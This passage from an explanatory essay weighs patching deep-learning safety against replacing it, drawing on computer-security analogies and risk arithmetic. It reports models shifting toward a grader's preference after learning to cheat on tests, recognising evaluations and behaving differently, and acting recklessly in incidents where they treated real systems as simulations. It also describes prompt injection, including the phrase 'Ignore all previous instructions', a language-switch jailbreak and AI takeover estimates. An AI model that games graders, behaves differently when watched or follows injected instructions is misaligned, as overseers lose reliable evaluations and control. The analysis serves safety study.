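A model that followed its developers would have kept the promise more often in the first case, since the documents said that the leaders wanted honesty. The later version kept it less often in that case, and often stated this choice in its written reasoning. A separate experiment compared an ordinary open model with a version that had learned to cheat on tests during training. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat.

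The o3 result may not carry over to the models people use today, which do get safety training. But Højmark and colleagues point out that safety training could fail in a way that is hard to detect. If a model mostly follows the grader, punishing a bad action may only teach it what graders punish. It would then score well on every test that has a grader, and nobody could predict what it would do without one.

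Bengio's account is compatible with Anthropic's, since it suggests where the faults Anthropic describes came from. The two accounts point to different remedies, and each side has a stake in its own, as Bengio leads the development of Scientist AI and Anthropic sells models trained in the way he criticises. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test favours the view that developers can fix such faults within the present method. The o3 experiment favours Bengio's view, at least on rewards. The incidents offer less support for his point about survival, because the models were mostly pursuing tasks that testers had given them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety, so both companies seem to accept part of his diagnosis.

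### When a model recognises a test

Newer models more often show signs of recognising that they are being tested. Using the scoring method described above, Anthropic found that this recognition affected a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The 96% figure is higher partly because a model can consider this possibility without acting on it.

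Test results for such a model could be too favourable, or they could exaggerate bad behaviour. They would be too favourable if the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, so the 3.1% in the sandbox test could mean that Mythos 5.2 respects limits more, that it recognises the test more often, or both. They might exaggerate bad behaviour if the test looks artificial, because in Anthropic's four incidents the models treated real systems as part of a simulation and acted more recklessly as a result.

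cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of this effect in Mythos 5.2. The complaint is fair, because the effect is measurable in principle. Researchers could try to suppress the internal pattern that goes with "this is a test", run the same scenarios again, and compare the rates. They would also have to check that suppressing it didn't disturb anything else.

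### METR's review

The most thorough outside judgement of these layers so far comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from its models was unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes that argument in eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Several claims are graded only "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the listed limitations include the possibility that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

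METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and safety training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Non-public examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

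The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages but did neither. Future reviews should be able to use more information, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team now has access similar to an employee's.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who analyses each new system card, reached much the same view of the next model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he tentatively agrees that the risk remains low but describes such ratings as "ultimately a function of vibes". Cotra likewise says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.

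If METR is right about the reason, the argument for safety gets weaker as models become more capable. The best retrofits in ordinary software don't have this problem. A bounds check, for example, stops out-of-bounds writes just as reliably when the attacker is more skilled.

### What would make a safeguard a guarantee?

An added safeguard is a guarantee if someone can state exactly which failure it prevents, if every action that could cause the failure has to pass through it, and if its decision is always correct, even when a user or the model itself works against it. The current layers compare as follows:

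| Layer | Exact rule? | Does every relevant action pass through it? | Always correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | No | There is no separate check | No |
| Classifiers | No | They can screen every request in the areas they cover | No |
| Interpretability checks | No | Only the activity that researchers examine | No |
| AI monitors | No | Only where developers connect them | No |
| A blocked network connection | Yes | Yes, if engineers set it up properly | Yes, if the blocking equipment works |

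None of the learned layers meets that standard. Classifiers come closest because they can check everything a user sends, but "helps with a cyberattack" has no exact definition, and a network that has learned to recognise such content will sometimes be wrong. Combining layers lowers the risk, but by less than if their errors were independent.

Ordinary code and hardware outside the neural network can limit what an AI agent does, regardless of its training. An agent on a machine with no network connection can't break into another company's server over the internet. A payment system can refuse any transfer above $100 that a person hasn't approved. These are old methods of confinement, and they work on AI agents for the same reason they work on C programs.

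They are also easy to lose. A configuration mistake left the connection open in Anthropic's incidents, while UK AISI opened its connection deliberately to give the models the tools a real attacker would have. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, which the institute put in place before resuming most of its tests. An agent usually needs some access to the outside world to do useful work, and each permission narrows what confinement can guarantee. Confinement also doesn't stop a chatbot from giving someone harmful advice, because that requires no permissions.

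## Will AI safety come from retrofitting deep learning or from replacing it?

Once an AI agent has permission to act, its safety depends partly on what it learned in training, and nobody can yet guarantee that part. Some researchers respond by improving training and monitoring, while others want a different design.

### Christiano's case for known methods

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later led safety research at OpenAI and helped invent training on human feedback, argued that researchers should work on the kind of AI they already knew how to build. He thought advanced AI might not need any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, only existing learning methods with far more computing power. He called this "prosaic" AI and put the probability of it at more than 10%.

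He had several reasons to focus on this possibility even though it might be unlikely. Researchers could start immediately because the main questions didn't depend on details they would learn later. He guessed that safety work would matter about ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived that early would be more likely to use known methods. A different design would probably share some techniques with existing ones. Even failure would be useful, since the field probably wouldn't change course without strong evidence that known methods couldn't be made safe.

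Some researchers, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the task was hopeless. Christiano replied that calling a problem unsolvable requires ruling out every possible solution, and that nobody had come close to doing so.

His argument is mainly about what kind of AI will be built, and it has held up well on that point. In making it, he never claimed that deep learning was safe or that anyone had a method ready to make it safe.

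Safety work tied to a technology can become useless when the technology changes. In the 1890s New York had over 100,000 working horses, and businesses developed ways to deal with the manure. Cars removed that problem and brought new ones that street cleaners could not have prepared for. Safety work on today's neural networks could become obsolete in the same way, though nothing has replaced them in the ten years since Christiano wrote.

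Christiano is no more confident about safety now. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Writing from inside Anthropic, evhub (2025) takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, saying that most current models are pretty well aligned but future ones are a serious worry.

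Taylor (2016) explains that if safety methods stop working as AI improves, a large gap opens between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. Companies that ignore safety would then have the better product.

### How deep learning beat a more readable rival

Deep learning was once the challenger. Early commercial translation programs relied on handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules, so an engineer could trace a bad translation to a particular rule. Google replaced such a system with one based on statistics from translated texts, and in 2016 it began moving to neural networks. Each change improved the translations but made it harder to find out why the system had produced a particular one.

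Image recognition changed even faster. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. A neural network called AlexNet missed 15.3% of the photographs, while the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed visual features, missed 26.2%. Within a few years, nearly every leading entry was a neural network.

Better performance drove the displacement of Google's earlier translation system. Users could see that a translation was better, but few cared whether an engineer could explain it. Users also didn't have to do anything to switch, because Google changed the system behind the same text box. An established approach to AI can therefore lose its lead quickly, but probably only to one that does the job at least as well.

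Readable rules can still be unsafe, since thousands of them can interact in unexpected ways. A forum thread, *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, discusses designs that combine neural networks with readable programs. One commenter's answer seems a fair summary of the evidence. They say that nobody knows of such a design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but that the lack of safety research on these designs is still a big mistake.

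### How strong is the lock-in?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. Even that would be far less than the hundreds of billions that the leading AI companies are spending between them.

Bengio thinks attention is even scarcer than money, because companies are so busy making small improvements to the current method that they hardly have time to consider another. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that a leading company could fall behind if it moved 20% of its staff to an alternative that failed. A company that is already losing has more reason to take that risk, though neither of them could name one likely to do so.

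How much holds deep learning in place depends on how much of it a rival would change:

| Change | What people would have to replace | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | A setting in the customer's software, and perhaps some instructions | Weak |
| A different training objective | Data preparation, training code and the trained network | Moderate |
| Something other than neural networks | Chips, software libraries and many researchers' skills | Strong |

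AI is very different from C on the first row. Companies still depend on C code that is decades old, but they replace AI models within months. If developers trained all new models with a safer method, those models would account for most use within a year or two, and no one would have to rewrite the old ones. The main exceptions would be older models that people have downloaded and can keep running.

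For most customers, the main obstacle to leaving deep learning is that nobody offers a safer system that does the same work, rather than the cost of switching.

### Six comparisons with computer security

In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), Williams-King, Le, Bengio and a fourth author make the most detailed case that AI is repeating the mistakes of software. They liken safety fine-tuning, extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, to decades of patching C. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers design models for safety from the beginning.

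They first compare memory corruption with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model should treat only as data. C programs keep data and return addresses in the same memory, and a language model similarly receives its developer's instructions and the user's words as one text. For 22 months, "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models.

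The comparison with C holds, but language models may be harder to retrofit. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current language models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt. C doesn't check array bounds either, but each array has a definite end, so engineers know what a check should enforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports David C's warning that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

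Williams-King and colleagues also compare the search for jailbreaks with the search for unknown software flaws, because in both cases attacking takes less effort than defending. They cite about 9,000 papers on fooling image classifiers, which produced no satisfactory long-term defence. The comparison is weaker now than it was in 2025, because outside testers have since failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5's classifiers. AI companies can also watch for attacks on their own servers and update every user at once, which the maker of a C program usually can't.

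The third comparison is with internet routing, where engineers also added security to a design that lacked it. The evidence is a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to answer a question in Japanese about the tools needed to break a car, but began listing a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver when the same question came with a request to answer in English. Williams-King and colleagues suspect that the safety training had examples in both languages but none that mixed them.

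Fine-tuning fails because its examples cover so few of the possible requests, whereas secure routing fails mainly because many networks don't take part. *Security Mindset*, an essay by a security tester with more than twenty years' experience, offers a better parallel to fine-tuning. One client's website let attackers post code that would run in other visitors' browsers. The client could have fixed this permanently by converting posted text to a harmless form before displaying it. Instead, it wrote a new filter for each attack the tester demonstrated, and the tester reported the same flaw every year. Unlike this client, AI developers have no permanent fix available.

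The comparison between routing and reward hacking is weaker still. Williams-King and colleagues liken reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what people wanted, to a network operator announcing false routes to attract traffic. A signature can prove who made an announcement, but it can't show whether a reward matches what people want.

Their warning about tests has become more relevant. Some malicious programs look for signs of an analyst's virtual machine, such as a small hard drive, and behave well if they find them. Christiano says AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The 2026 measurements of test awareness support the comparison between AI systems and these programs. AI may be harder to examine than a malicious program, because an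 analyst can find the program's check in code that a programmer wrote.

Williams-King and colleagues argue that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods. They cite the space shuttle's flight software, on which NASA spent about $30 million a year. Its 400,000 lines had four bugs, or 0.01 per 1,000 lines, while ordinary professional code of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000. But the software owed its quality mostly to exact requirements, reviews and testing, so it is better evidence for spending money on careful engineering than for using formal proofs.

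### Where AI differs from software

Software engineers could end the contest with attackers over memory bugs because one rule defines memory safety for every program. Nobody has a rule like that for harmlessness, and Bengio says a formula for harm is essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. His predictor would instead judge harm from descriptions in ordinary language, and would tend to reject an action when the meaning was uncertain. This approach needs no formula, but it can't give the certainty of a bounds check.

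Rust also matched C's speed, whereas no alternative to deep learning matches its abilities. Bengio expects Scientist AI to do better than an ordinary model with the same data and computing power, because it would learn causes and reason in a more structured way. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing heavily in such a method if it worked. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He has now published a safety case, but testing the method's abilities requires a trained model.

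The most important difference may be how much time is available. More than fifty years passed between Hoare's array checks and the first stable version of Rust, and the delay wasn't fatal to computing. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano sees a high risk of AI systems taking control from humanity within three years. Patel reports that Christiano puts the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed. If development doesn't slow, Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year. These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them in advance.

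A short deadline favours retrofits, because they are the only safeguards already in place on leading models. But a short deadline also makes retrofits less trustworthy. Software defences improved because engineers studied many real attacks, and *Security Mindset* warns that AI researchers may not get several real examples of each kind of failure. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. A pause would also give both approaches more time.

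### From 50% to 10%, or from 10% to zero?

Wiblin described how he thinks many safety researchers reason. If the chance of disaster is 50% because companies are being reckless, patching the worst problems could reduce it to 10%, a gain of 40 percentage points. A much safer design could then remove only the last 10 points, a quarter of the gain from patching.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that patching comes first and is certain to work. A perfect replacement that started from 50% would gain 50 points. Let p be the chance that patching works, and q the chance that a replacement works and companies adopt it in time. If the two chances are independent, the risk in percent is:

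```
Patching only:     50 − 40p
Replacement only:  50 × (1 − q)
Both:              (50 − 40p) × (1 − q)
```

Some invented values show how much the odds of success matter:

| Patching works | Replacement works | Risk with patching only | Risk with replacement only | Risk with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 18% | 45% | 16.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 24% |
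| 20% | 20% | 42% | 40% | 33.6% |

Replacement alone beats patching alone only if q is more than four-fifths of p. There is no large working example of a replacement, so q is probably well below that threshold, which makes patching the better choice for anyone who could fund only one approach.

Funding replacement as well as patching always reduces the risk further if the money for replacement is extra. If it comes out of the patching budget, the effect depends on how much the cut lowers patching's chance of working. Suppose patching alone has a 50% chance of working, which leaves a risk of 30%, and moving some of its money to a replacement gives the replacement a 5% chance. If the move lowers patching's chance to 49%, the risk falls to 28.9%, but if it lowers it to 45%, the risk rises to 30.4%. A small drop is more likely when patching already has far more money than replacement, because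 the last few million spent on patching then add little.

The benefit also depends on whether the two approaches fail for the same reasons. In the third row of the table, the combined risk is 24% if they succeed or fail independently. It would be 28% if replacement worked only where patching also worked, for example because both needed a slower race between companies, and 20% if replacement worked only where patching failed. A replacement is therefore most valuable if it doesn't share the assumptions behind current safety training.

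In Wiblin's example, the risk of disaster also arises only once. If it returned with each of five generations of AI, the total risk would be 97% without patches and 41% with them. Patching would still cut the total by 56 points, but a design that permanently removed the risk would cut it by another 41, nearly three-quarters as much.

Bengio replied that on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to zero is infinitely better. This is true but not very helpful, because expected losses depend on the probability itself, not its logarithm, and his method promises a very small risk rather than none. He argues much more convincingly that the approaches aren't mutually exclusive and that developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. He adds that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable to him.

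### Between patching and replacement

Bengio's proposal is a compromise that keeps enough of deep learning to be a compatible replacement, much as Rust was for C.

Using the predictor as a guardrail could still be expensive. Wiblin estimated that training a second model as able as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing cost, far above the 10% overhead that most software defences had to stay under. Bengio agreed that this was roughly right but thinks a guardrail could need less computing because it would specialise in predicting harm. The extra cost would also be smaller for a company that already pays for a full-sized monitor. For example, Wiblin said Anthropic had chosen its model Mythos to monitor Mythos. A separately trained predictor would be less likely than a copy of the agent to share the agent's faults.

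Starting from an existing model would be cheaper than training a new one. Bengio says it would lose the mathematical guarantee but might still make the model more honest. He also wants to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. Any loss of ability is hard to measure, because his team found that a little extra training on anything lowered most open models' benchmark scores. He suspects the developers had tuned those models too closely to the benchmarks.

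Bengio expects the first customers to be in fields where mistakes are especially serious. Banks and armed forces are plausible examples, and both could provide a niche like the one Ada found in aviation. A commenter in the forum thread suggests reaching a wider market by showing that a safer method works and causes only modest delay, then persuading a leading company to adopt it, perhaps by selling it the start-up. Such absorption seems more realistic than trying to overtake the leaders.

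Developers can also leave the model as it is and put trustworthy components around it. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the NCSC's advice to treat language models as "confusable deputies" and limit the damage they can do. Suppose an assistant reads a customer's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward all recent invoices to a stranger. If the part that reads email has no capability to send anything, the attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

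The protection is strong because ordinary code enforces it, and engineers could verify that code. But someone has to decide what the assistant may send after it reads the message. If the model can pass a request to another component to send a reply, an attacker may be able to misuse that request. A person could approve each message, but that would remove much of the convenience.

AI could also make changing designs cheaper, as it did when Bun moved to Rust. AI systems could relabel training data, rewrite training software and adapt programs for new chips. But they wouldn't remove the cost of the computing power needed to train a large model, and they would also speed up work on ordinary models. ARIA changed its plans partly because those models had improved so quickly.

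Christiano and Bengio disagree about how much to rely on AI systems for help with safety. According to Patel's summary, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while AI is rapidly improving itself. Bengio calls letting an untrusted system design its successor a crazy and dangerous bet, because the system could hide flaws that people wouldn't notice. The danger is much smaller when people can check the result independently. A proof checker can reject a bad proof from any source, but no comparable test can certify a new training method.

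### Would regulation favour a safer design?

The main proposals in the United States would require AI models to be tested but would not prescribe their design. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would also require approval before release. A measure described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. None of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

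Campaigners are asking for much the same thing. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked for binding standards, independent evaluations and mandatory audits (ARI, 2026). The European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify how to train a model.

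Companies will probably meet such rules by improving their existing models, as software makers did under the Orange Book's C2 class. Mandatory approval before release would be stronger, because a company couldn't avoid it by selling an uncertified model. But if approval depended mainly on observed behaviour, it would reward models that do well in tests, including any that detect that they are being tested.

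A regulator could favour safer designs without prescribing a particular one by requiring evidence, beyond test results, that the chance of a specified catastrophe is below a fixed limit. Developers would have a reason to pay for designs that made this evidence easier to produce. But the regulator would need a way to judge the evidence, and nobody can yet calculate the terms in LawZero's safety case.

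Bengio argues that governments would find it easier to impose strict rules once a safe and capable design existed, because they now fear handing an advantage to other countries. Governments therefore want a working design before they require one, but its developers need the money that a requirement would bring. Public funding could pay for a demonstration, as it did for CHERI, although CHERI still lacks customers.

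Liability could help sooner, because it would reward any method that prevented harm. Bengio thinks it could make larger investments in safety profitable even in the short term. But the payments would have to be large. *Security Mindset* gives the example of TJX, a retailer that suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price quickly recovered.
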